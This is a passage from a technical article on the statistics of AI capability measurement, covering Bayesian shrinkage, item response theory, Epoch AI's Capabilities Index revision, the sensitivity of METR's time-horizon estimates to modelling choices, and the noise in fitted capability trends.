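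A prior that is flat on the logarithm of the standard deviation also causes trouble, although it looks neutral. It puts unlimited weight on values near zero, so the analysis reduces to complete pooling.

"Fewer than 20 data points per evaluation" doesn't fully describe a small dataset, because the number of groups also matters. Fifteen items in each of 40 subdomains may be enough to estimate the variance between subdomains well, but three domains with fifteen items each are not enough. In that case, the analyst should show how the answer changes under several priors.

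### Two-parameter item response theory

The models above add effects together, so a harder task lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount. But some tasks separate strong models from weak ones much better than others. Two-parameter IRT allows for this by giving each item a slope as well as a difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the item's difficulty and α is the slope, also called discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, fits a similar curve to each model's results.

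The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as one item, and the formula gives a model's expected score on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. As a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

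The slopes also determine how much each benchmark counts. Suppose a model scores 25% on ARC-AGI, which fits an ability of 140, and 59% on WeirdML, which fits an ability of 150. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the ability that best fits both scores is about 142, because a small change in ability changes the ARC-AGI score more than the WeirdML score. Doubling a benchmark's slope roughly quadruples its weight, at least for models near its difficulty.

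Without priors, IRT can fail to give a usable ability estimate when results are sparse. Suppose a model solves all five of the items it has tried, each with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. No finite ability fits best, because a higher ability always makes five successes more likely. With a normal prior on ability, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability is 1.18. At that ability, the model has a 76% chance of solving another such item. If it had solved 50 out of 50, the most probable ability under the same prior would be 2.82, and the chance would be 94%.

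The same thing happens to items. If no model has solved an item, no finite difficulty fits best, and a prior keeps the estimate near the difficulty of other items. If every model above a certain ability solves an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting slope is infinite. This easily happens when only a few models have been tested on an item, and it gives the item far too much weight. A prior on slopes pulls the estimate back toward the usual range.

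### Putting benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark can track AI models for long, because the best models eventually score close to 100%. The ECI solves this by linking benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder. The ECI can then place a new model tested only on the harder benchmark on the same scale as an old model tested only on the easier one. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* page, the ECI used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026.

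The formula alone doesn't fix that scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore always sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150.

Until November 2026, the ECI came from a least-squares fit. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* page describes the method, which chooses abilities, difficulties and slopes to minimise

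sum of (expected score − observed score)² + a small penalty × sum of squared parameters

The penalty pulls every parameter slightly toward zero, much as a normal prior centred on zero would. Epoch AI included it mainly to make the fitting easier, not to correct for luck.

Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for replacing this method. The new version gives each benchmark its own level of noise, σ. A model's observed score then varies around its expected score, p, with

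standard deviation = 2σ√(p(1 − p))

If σ is 0.1, a typical value under the prior, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 6 points at 90%. This noise includes more than sampling error. A model that is better at chess than its general ability implies will score higher than expected on a chess benchmark, however many puzzles it attempts.

The choice of priors determines which of the estimates the method shrinks.

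| Parameter | Prior | Partial pooling? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of each model | Flat from −50 to 50, before rescaling | No |
| Difficulty of each benchmark | Flat from −50 to 50, with the average fixed at 0 | No |
| Slope of each benchmark | Log-normal, with a spread estimated from all the benchmarks | Yes |
| Noise of each benchmark | Log-normal, with a centre and spread estimated from all the benchmarks | Yes |

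The spreads also have priors, which statisticians call hyperpriors. The hyperprior for slopes is centred on a spread of 0.5 in log units, which would put 95% of benchmarks' slopes between about 0.4 and 2.7 times the typical slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, whose slopes differ by a factor of 2.6, fit within that range. Dozens of benchmarks contribute to these estimates, so the hyperpriors matter much less than the prior did with four models.

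Because the prior on ability is flat, the new ECI doesn't pull a sparsely tested model toward the average of other models or toward a trend. Epoch AI uses only benchmark scores and assumes nothing about how ability relates to release date, developer or computing power. The old method shrank abilities slightly, and the move to Bayesian statistics removed that shrinkage. Partial pooling affects abilities only indirectly, by changing how much each benchmark counts. A record ECI score is therefore still subject to the winner's curse.

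With a flat prior, a model that had solved nearly everything would get a huge and almost meaningless ability estimate, as in the five-item example. Epoch AI avoids this by including a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to put the benchmarks on a common range, fall between 10% and 90%.

### What the Bayesian revision changed

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores changed by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4 (released in early 2023) and did not change notably for any frontier model.

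The average leaves out the weakest models, whose scores were least certain under the old method. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, before the revision, the 90% interval was 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5, then near the frontier, and 32.6 to 71.8 for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from 2023. A change of method could move a weak model's score by many points without affecting any conclusion about the frontier.

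The width of a model's interval on this scale shows how well the results place it relative to the two reference models, so intervals tend to widen with distance from them. The reference models themselves have no interval. GPT-5.1's interval was only 2.3 points wide, partly because that model is so close to GPT-5, a reference model whose score is fixed at 150. A few intervals were also very lopsided. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8.

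The revision makes direct comparisons easier. Epoch AI can estimate the chance that one model is more capable than another from the share of draws in which its ability is higher. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. You can't get these figures from two separate intervals. Uncertainty about a benchmark's difficulty shifts both models' estimated abilities in the same direction, so much of it cancels in the comparison, as it did with shared items.

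Published scores can change for reasons other than the new method. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, so new benchmark results, including other models' results, can change a model's score. Summaries on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in mid-September, and by 11 November its score was 169. Those 3 points equal about eleven weeks of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about 14 points a year.

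The beta distribution in the new method can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch AI changes scores of 100% to 99.9% before fitting. The index depends heavily on this cut-off, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

A calculation for a single benchmark shows why. With σ at 0.1, the best-fitting expected score for a perfect result is 98.8% if the result is clipped to 99.9%, and 99.3% if it is clipped to 99.99%. The IRT curve is almost flat near the top, so this 0.5-point difference raises the best-fitting ability by about 2 ECI points with ARC-AGI's slope and 6 with WeirdML's. In the full index, a model's other scores would keep its estimated ability lower, so the effect on the published figure should be smaller.

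### Missing scores

A hierarchical model can handle gaps in the data, but it normally assumes that the reasons for the gaps are unrelated to the missing results. Skipping an old benchmark because every new model scores close to 100% on it loses little information. But if a developer skips a benchmark because its model did badly, the remaining scores are too high on average.

Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the five with the highest scores relative to expectations. If scores typically miss their expected values by 10 points, the five published ones will be about 7 points too high on average. For a model near the middle of each curve, this would raise its estimated ability by about 1.4 ECI points if all the benchmarks had ARC-AGI's slope and by 3.7 if they had WeirdML's. That is one to three months of progress at the frontier's recent rate.

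Adding more results selected in the same way doesn't reduce the bias. If the developer published the best 40 of 80 results, the bias would be slightly larger and the interval much narrower. Partial pooling doesn't correct the bias either, because the selected errors are all in the same direction, and five inflated scores that agree with each other look like strong evidence.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges the problem. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they make the developer look good. In the example, adding five such results to the five published ones would roughly halve the bias. An analyst could also model how a developer's chance of publishing a score depends on the score. But that relationship is hard to estimate from published results alone, so the answer would depend heavily on assumptions.

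### Is a frontier model exchangeable with older ones?

Partial pooling of abilities relies on exchangeability. Units are exchangeable if swapping their labels would not change what the analyst expects of them. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of such units behaves as if each were drawn independently from one unknown distribution, which is what a hierarchical model assumes.

Units can differ and still be exchangeable, as long as nothing known beforehand sets some of them apart. But prior information usually does set a new frontier model apart. Its developer may have used far more computing power than before, and recent releases have generally beaten older ones.

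Suppose Z, which got nine out of ten right, is a new-generation system, and W, X and Y are a year old. Partial pooling toward the group gave Z an estimate of 71%. If a regression on release date predicts 80% for Z, and true scores vary around such predictions by the same 8 points, the estimate becomes 82%. This requires a weaker assumption, that the models are exchangeable after allowing for release date. However, the regression has to hold for models beyond the range it was fitted on, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, regressions fitted to weaker models did badly on stronger ones.

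The ECI's flat prior on ability avoids pulling a frontier model toward older ones, but the index still assumes that one curve per benchmark fits old and new models alike. That assumption can fail if developers train specifically for certain benchmarks, and Epoch AI says this can cause the index to overestimate some models. A specialised model can instead get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

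Each benchmark also provides less information about the newest models. For Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 in November 2026, the published curve predicts a score of 99.8% on ARC-AGI. Its actual result could reveal an unexpected weakness, but it would hardly distinguish an ability of 174 from one of 184. The model's estimated ability therefore depends mostly on the hardest benchmarks, whose difficulties and slopes Epoch AI has to estimate from the few models that do reasonably well on them.

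Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps the benchmark curves fixed and refits each model's ability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model needs results on at least two of them to get a score. Epoch AI doesn't shrink these scores toward the general ECI. In September, GPT-6 Astra had a mathematics score of 170 and a general score of 166. If the noise in such gaps had a standard deviation of 4 points and the true gaps had a standard deviation of 2, the shrinkage factor would be 0.8, and the best estimate of Astra's advantage in mathematics would be less than 1 point.

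Sometimes these gaps should be shrunk toward a value other than zero. Epoch AI found that most generations of Anthropic's Claude models did better in software engineering than expected from their general scores. That makes a Claude model's gap in software engineering more credible than the same gap for a model from a developer with no such record. A hierarchical model could account for this by giving each developer its own typical gap and shrinking each new model's gap toward it. It would then have to estimate how much developers differ, and only a handful have released enough frontier models to provide useful evidence.

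## How far do modelling choices move METR's time horizons?

METR also puts AI models of very different abilities on one scale, but its unit is human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, where length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

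For the strongest models, the estimated time horizon depends a lot on how the analyst fits the curve. Reasonable analyses of the same test results give Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a horizon of about 5 to 12 hours, while METR's own first estimate was 14.5 hours. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tried many alternative analyses and found that most of them lower recent 50% horizons. Barry still thought the choice of tasks was a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

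### A curve for each model

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take humans from about a second to 30 hours and fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. Each AI model attempts each task multiple times, usually six or eight, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

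METR fits a logistic curve to each AI model's results:

log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter IRT curve with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, except that the slope varies by AI model instead of by item.

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

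odds of success = (h / t)^β

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. METR's March 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 were 11 hours 59 minutes for the 50% horizon and about 70 minutes for the 80% horizon, which imply a slope of about 0.59. With that slope, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third. Opus 4.6 would then have an 81% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 37% chance on a 30-hour task.

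The fit weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between treating the 16 tasks as independent and treating them as one. METR found that dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

METR computes the 95% interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It resamples the task families, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task. It then recomputes the weights and refits the curve, and repeats all these steps many times. Resampling whole families keeps the interval from being too narrow when a model does well or badly on all the tasks in a family.

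METR's interval covers random variation in the choice of tasks and in the attempts, but not errors in the human times or in the shape of the curve. METR also runs the bootstrap separately for each AI model, so the intervals don't show how much of the variation from shared tasks would cancel when two models are compared directly.

*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, correctly points out that a single extra solved task can matter a great deal, especially at the top of the suite. But it goes too far in arguing that the logistic assumption makes an exponential trend almost automatic because a new model that solves one more task will tend to land on the line. METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the curves, so if each new model solved the same tasks as the last one, the horizon would stay flat.

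### Few tasks at the top

According to METR (2026), version 1.1 of the suite raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. That narrowed the intervals for strong models, but not enough for Opus 4.6, released the following month, or its successors.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. So it could do some tasks of this length, but 19 tasks are too few to tell whether its horizon was 8 hours or 30.

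The next record was harder to measure. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. At the same time, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Five tasks provide very little information on their own. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is 50%, and it either always solves a given task or always fails it, its observed rate on five tasks has a standard error of 22 percentage points. On Opus 4.6's curve, tasks with a 50% chance of success are five times as long as tasks with a 72% chance. The estimate therefore relies on the curve to extend results from shorter tasks to longer ones. The upper limits of both intervals, 66 and 55 hours, are longer than any task in the suite.

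This is why small modelling choices matter so much for the strongest models. Suppose we know from the results that a model succeeds 81% of the time on one-hour tasks. Its horizon is 12 hours if the slope is 0.59 and 14.6 hours if the slope is 0.55.

### Pulling the slope toward the wrong target

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit penalized the square of each slope, which pulled the slopes toward zero. Statisticians call this regularization, and the old version of the ECI had a similar penalty.

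A slope of zero would mean that AI models are just as likely to succeed on a 30-hour task as on a one-minute task, which is implausible. The penalty was weak enough that the slopes stayed well above zero, but it made all the curves slightly too shallow. The effect on a model's 50% horizon depended on how strong the model was.

A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks in the suite, so its results mainly show how often it succeeds on tasks shorter than its horizon. Given that success rate, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which raises the horizon. A weak model's results mainly show how often it fails on longer tasks, so a shallower curve lowers its horizon. For example, if it succeeds 10% of the time on one-hour tasks, lowering the slope from 0.59 to 0.55 reduces its horizon from about 87 seconds to 66. The penalty therefore inflated the horizons of the strongest models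 and deflated those of the weakest.

When METR corrected the mistake, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The penalty had also generally made the 80% horizons too low, most of all for older models.

Shrinking the slopes can improve predictions if they are pulled toward their common average instead of zero. Barry tested this with a form of cross-validation. For each AI model and task family, Barry fitted the curve without that model's attempts at that family, predicted the missing results, and measured the error. Predictions kept improving as the pull toward the average got stronger, and were best under complete pooling, the limiting case in which every AI model has the same slope. Complete pooling had lower error than all the other curves METR tried, on both measures of error.

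The noise in each model's estimated slope is so large compared with the real differences between slopes that the best shrinkage factor is close to 1. About 230 tasks are too few to estimate a separate slope for each AI model, though the true slopes may still differ.

For Opus 4.6, the common slope is steeper than the slope from its own results, and the horizon falls to about 8 hours 20 minutes.

| Treatment of the slope | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
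|---|---|
| Pulled toward zero (before March 2026) | about 14 h 30 min |
| Estimated from Opus 4.6 alone (the fix) | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every AI model | about 8 h 20 min |

Shrinkage toward zero raised the estimate, and shrinkage toward the average lowered it by a larger amount. The common slope also doesn't shrink each model's ability. It changes Opus 4.6's horizon only by changing the shape of its curve, not by pulling the horizon toward those of weaker models.

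The cross-validation can only test predictions for tasks in the suite, most of which are much shorter than 8 hours. A common slope could predict these tasks best and still be wrong for the longest tasks, where a frontier model's horizon lies.

### Failures on easy tasks

Strong AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and the logistic curve fits these failures badly. The curve approaches 100% quickly as tasks get shorter, so it gives failure on a very easy task a very low probability. A failure with a predicted probability of 0.1% lowers the log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit, ten times as much as one with a predicted probability of 50%. The best-fitting curve is therefore shallower, which again raises a strong model's 50% horizon.

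To show the size of the effect, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes was a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Ideally, a measure of capability would not fall when a model makes fewer mistakes. However, the change had a large effect only on Opus 4.6, probably because that model was closest to the limit of what the suite can measure.

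The two horizons move in opposite directions because the same two parameters have to fit the whole curve. METR (2026) acknowledged that better results on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon.

Barry tried several curves that are less affected by failures on easy tasks. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so even a trivial task has a small chance of failure. Others approach 100% more slowly, are fitted by minimising squared error instead of maximising the likelihood, or follow local averages without assuming a fixed shape. For Opus 4.6, the highest reasonable 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. For most other models, the choice of curve mattered less.

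Several of these curves predicted held-out tasks about as well as the logistic did, so the data give little reason to prefer one of them. They generally give lower 50% horizons than the published ones, by up to 35% for recent models.

### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained on it, deliberately or not. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%, and increases are about as common as decreases. For Opus 4.6, the horizon falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

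METR traced the fall almost entirely to a handful of tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of the five, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had success rates of 0, 25, 25 and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had rates of 100, 100, 86 and 100%. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones, although a fall that large looks like contamination. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other optimisation tasks.

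The scores therefore seem legitimate, and 7 hours 11 minutes is better seen as the estimate for a different set of tasks than as a correction of the 12-hour figure. If METR had included five more optimisation problems, its estimate would probably have been above 12 hours, and if it had included none, the estimate would have been close to 7 hours 11 minutes. New private optimisation problems would test whether the scores come from real strength or memorised answers, since only real strength would carry over to them.

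### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look

All these analyses treat the human times as exact, though they are far from exact. METR estimated the noise by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing advance estimates with timed successes on tasks that had both. About 80% of individual times are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. On a natural-log scale, these correspond to standard deviations of 0.78 for a single timed success and 1.05 for an estimate.

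Regression to the mean also applies to task lengths. The tasks recorded as longest will tend to be ones METR overestimated, just as the models with the highest scores tend to be lucky. If a task recorded as 20 hours really takes 10, a model that solves it gets too much credit.

The usual shrinkage formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the true lengths in a group of tasks centre on one hour, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log scale, or a factor of about 4.5. A researcher estimates that one of the tasks takes 24 hours. The noise variance is 1.05², or 1.10, and the true variance is 1.5², or 2.25, so B is 1.10/(1.10 + 2.25), or 0.33. Moving the researcher's estimate a third of the way toward one hour on the log scale gives a best estimate of 8.4 hours. If four people had completed the task, with a geometric mean of 24 hours, the noise variance would be 0.15 and the best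 estimate would be 19.6 hours.

The long tasks need this correction most because METR more often had to guess their lengths, as Cotra notes. But one hour may be the wrong value to shrink them toward. METR set out to build some tasks that would take a day or more, so those tasks aren't exchangeable with the rest of the suite. If their true lengths centre on 16 hours and typically differ from that by a factor of 2, the best estimate for the 24-hour task is about 18 hours. The size of the correction depends heavily on what the task's designers knew, which nobody has measured.

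Noise in the task lengths also flattens the curve. Some tasks labelled long are really short and easy, and vice versa, so success appears to depend less on length than it does. As with the old penalty, the flatter curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon.

Barry tried a crude remedy, treating every task longer than 8 hours as if it took exactly 8. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, but some stayed above 8 hours, so the high estimates do not depend on a few greatly overestimated task lengths. However, the cap does not correct errors below 8 hours, such as a 6-hour label on a task that really takes 2.

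### Removing noise by adding more

The more ambitious remedy in METR's analysis is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can take the noise out of the recorded lengths, but an analyst who knows roughly how much there is can add more and see what happens. The steps are:

1. Multiply each recorded length by a random factor. The log variance of that factor is λ times the noise variance the length already has, which is 0.78²/n for a task with n timed successes and 1.05² for an estimate.
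2. Fit the curve to the altered data and record the horizon. Do this for 200 altered datasets at each level of λ.
3. Fit a simple exponential relationship between λ and the horizon, as a multiple of the original horizon: multiple = e^(bλ).
4. Extend the relationship back to λ = −1, the point at which the noise would be zero.

The very short tasks keep their recorded lengths, because METR timed them in a different way and they hardly affect the results.

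For Opus 4.6, adding noise lengthened the horizons, so reducing it should shorten them. The 50% horizon falls by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but the 80% horizon rises by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The fitted relationship implies that doubling the noise variance would raise the 50% horizon by about 57% on average, though the middle 95% of simulations ranged from no change to a 150% rise.

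Barry concluded that the true correction for frontier models could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% reduction. This caution is appropriate because SIMEX extends a trend into a region where there cannot be any data, and its results depend on assuming the right form and amount of noise. SIMEX barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, because those horizons were well within the range of task lengths in the suite.

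The correction also brings the curves closer together. The uncorrected horizons in the table's last three rows are the corrected ones divided by the published percentage changes. The Weibull curve, from survival analysis, treats a failure on a longer task like a death at a later age.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, SIMEX | Private tasks only, SIMEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic with its own slope | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
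| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic with the common slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The common-slope estimate falls by only 6%. Sharing a slope with models well inside the suite's range seems to prevent most of the distortion that noisy lengths cause in Opus 4.6's own slope. The close agreement in the third column is encouraging but isn't independent confirmation, because every row uses the same tasks and noise assumptions.

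Applying SIMEX and using only the private tasks gives a horizon close to 5.3 hours, the lower end of the original 95% interval. SIMEX is a plausible correction, but dropping the public tasks changes what the test measures, because it removes what seems to be a real strength of Opus 4.6.

### The people who failed

Errors in the human times can also make the horizons too low. METR averages the times of successful attempts only. If someone gives up on a hard task after ten hours, that attempt doesn't affect the task's recorded length, although it suggests the task takes longer than the successful times imply.

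*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-examined the human times in late November and carried their uncertainty through to the horizons. Allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If this correction and the SIMEX correction multiplied together, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of about 10 to 11 hours, not far below the published 12. Nobody has tested whether they combine that way, but applying only the SIMEX correction, which lowers the horizon, would not give an unbiased estimate.

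The reanalysis also found that treating the human times as uncertain widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, because independent errors partly average out across tasks. If instead all the times were off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the errors wouldn't average out, and the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3.

METR's choice of whom to time could easily produce a systematic error. METR says its recorded times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in an ordinary job, because the people it hires have little background on the task. A new contractor and an established employee could both count as "a human expert" but take quite different amounts of time on the same task.

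A factor that applies equally to every task multiplies every horizon by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how fast horizons are doubling. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times were much more stable than the horizons. An error that grows with task difficulty would be more serious. For example, if METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, the longest recorded times would be too short relative to the others. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for the necessary records.

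### One curve shape for all the models

Both the penalty and the common slope concern how steep the logistic curve should be. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question its shape. METR assumes that each doubling of human time reduces an AI model's log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, and required only that difficulty never decrease as human time increases:

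log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log of human time)

The slope β and the function f are the same for every AI model. Barry had already fitted a separate monotone spline to each AI model, but these didn't beat the common-slope logistic. One model's results are too sparse to determine a flexible curve, but the pooled results of 26 models are enough.

Their second version, a hierarchical IRT model, also gives each task its own difficulty, equal to f plus a family effect and a task effect. It estimates a task's difficulty by combining the AI results on that task with the difficulty predicted from the time humans take, much as Fay and Herriot combined a local sample with a regression. It assumes no shared distribution for the AI models' abilities, so it doesn't pull a strong model's estimated ability toward those of weaker models.

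The second version also allows for the fact that repeated attempts at a task usually have the same outcome, by giving them less weight. In 83% of the sets of attempts, all the attempts succeed or all fail. That share would be about 60% if attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates the common-slope logistic predicts.

Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. They made 12 comparisons, using four measures of error with three ways of weighting the tasks for each. One measure tests the horizon directly by counting failures on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and successes on longer ones.

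METR's common-slope curve beat its original, separate-slope curve in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which supports Barry's result. Both new versions beat the common-slope curve in all 12. The comparisons overlap heavily, though, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent ones would. The evidence also comes mainly from pooling the AI models, since for most individual models the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

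The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in that range that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows the two as equal steps.

The spline changes the estimates most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons are outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, both new versions give almost the same horizons as the common-slope logistic. So this reanalysis improves the estimates for mid-range models but adds little about the strongest ones. It also treats the recorded human times as accurate, so its horizons still include any bias from noisy task lengths.

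Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the estimated abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the new horizons did. METR's straight line averages over the flat stretch, so it recovers the models' overall ability well even where its conversion into minutes is poor. METR's chart is therefore more reliable for comparing the abilities of AI models than for reading a horizon literally as a length of time.

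### Longer tasks and harder judgments

No curve can fully make up for a shortage of long tasks, and METR changed its tasks in its November 2026 update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on tasks relevant to speeding up AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the old suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Measured on the new tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, according to Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

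A working week is longer than any task in the old suite, so the update extends the data well past the point where METR had called its measurements unreliable. In appendices, Kinniment and colleagues describe how they estimated difficulty and human times, diagnostics for the horizons, and a modelling method they call MCI.

Very long tasks are expensive to time, though, and using estimates instead would introduce a different kind of uncertainty. If the new estimates are as noisy as the old ones, a task labelled as 40 hours has about an 80% chance of actually taking between 10 and 160 hours. Much of that noise would average out across many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate week-long projects would not. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty might not keep rising at the same rate beyond a day of human work. The curve could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become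 steeper.

An automatic scorer can't mark the open-ended tasks. In one, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers judged the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Estimating a time horizon requires a clear pass or fail for each attempt, but on tasks like these the result also depends on who is judging and what standard they use.

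## Do steep capability trends slow down as more models arrive?

A trend that looks unusually steep after a few releases will usually look less steep once more models arrive, for the same reason that an unusually high score tends to fall on a retest. But this is only true on average. The two best-known trends in AI capability, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, both seemed to speed up in 2024 and 2025, and neither has slowed since. Shrinking their estimated growth rates heavily toward the long-run rates would have predicted too little progress.

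### How noisy is a fitted slope?

To measure its trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, plotted against release date. If the logarithm is to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings a year, and 12 divided by the slope is the doubling time in months. The slope has a standard error of

scatter / √(sum of (release date − average release date)²)

where the scatter is the typical vertical distance between a release and the line. Some of the scatter is measurement error, and some comes from real differences between releases.

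Suppose six evenly spaced releases cover one year, with a scatter of 0.5 doublings around the trend. The releases fall 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 years on either side of the midpoint, so the squared distances add up to 0.70 and the standard error of the slope is 0.5/√0.70, or 0.60 doublings a year. The table shows how the standard error changes with the number of releases and the length of the window.

| Releases | Window | Standard error (doublings a year) |
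|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 months | 1.20 |
| 6 | 1 year | 0.60 |
| 12 | 1 year | 0.46 |
| 6 | 2 years | 0.30 |
| 12 | 2 years | 0.23 |

Doubling the window halves the standard error, but doubling the number of releases within the same year reduces it by less than a quarter. Even a large number of releases over a few months is therefore weak evidence of the pace of progress.

A scatter of half a doubling is realistic. In January 2026, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. On a log scale, that interval implies a standard error of about 0.54 doublings. Errors that affect every model equally don't change the slope, but errors in the longest tasks do, because they mostly affect the newest models.

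### Shrinking a slope

Suppose the six releases show 3 doublings a year, or one every 4 months. The long-run rate is 1.7 a year, or one about every 7 months, and the analyst expects the true rate in a particular period to differ from that with a standard deviation of 0.5. The usual formula then gives

B = 0.60² / (0.60² + 0.5²) = 0.59

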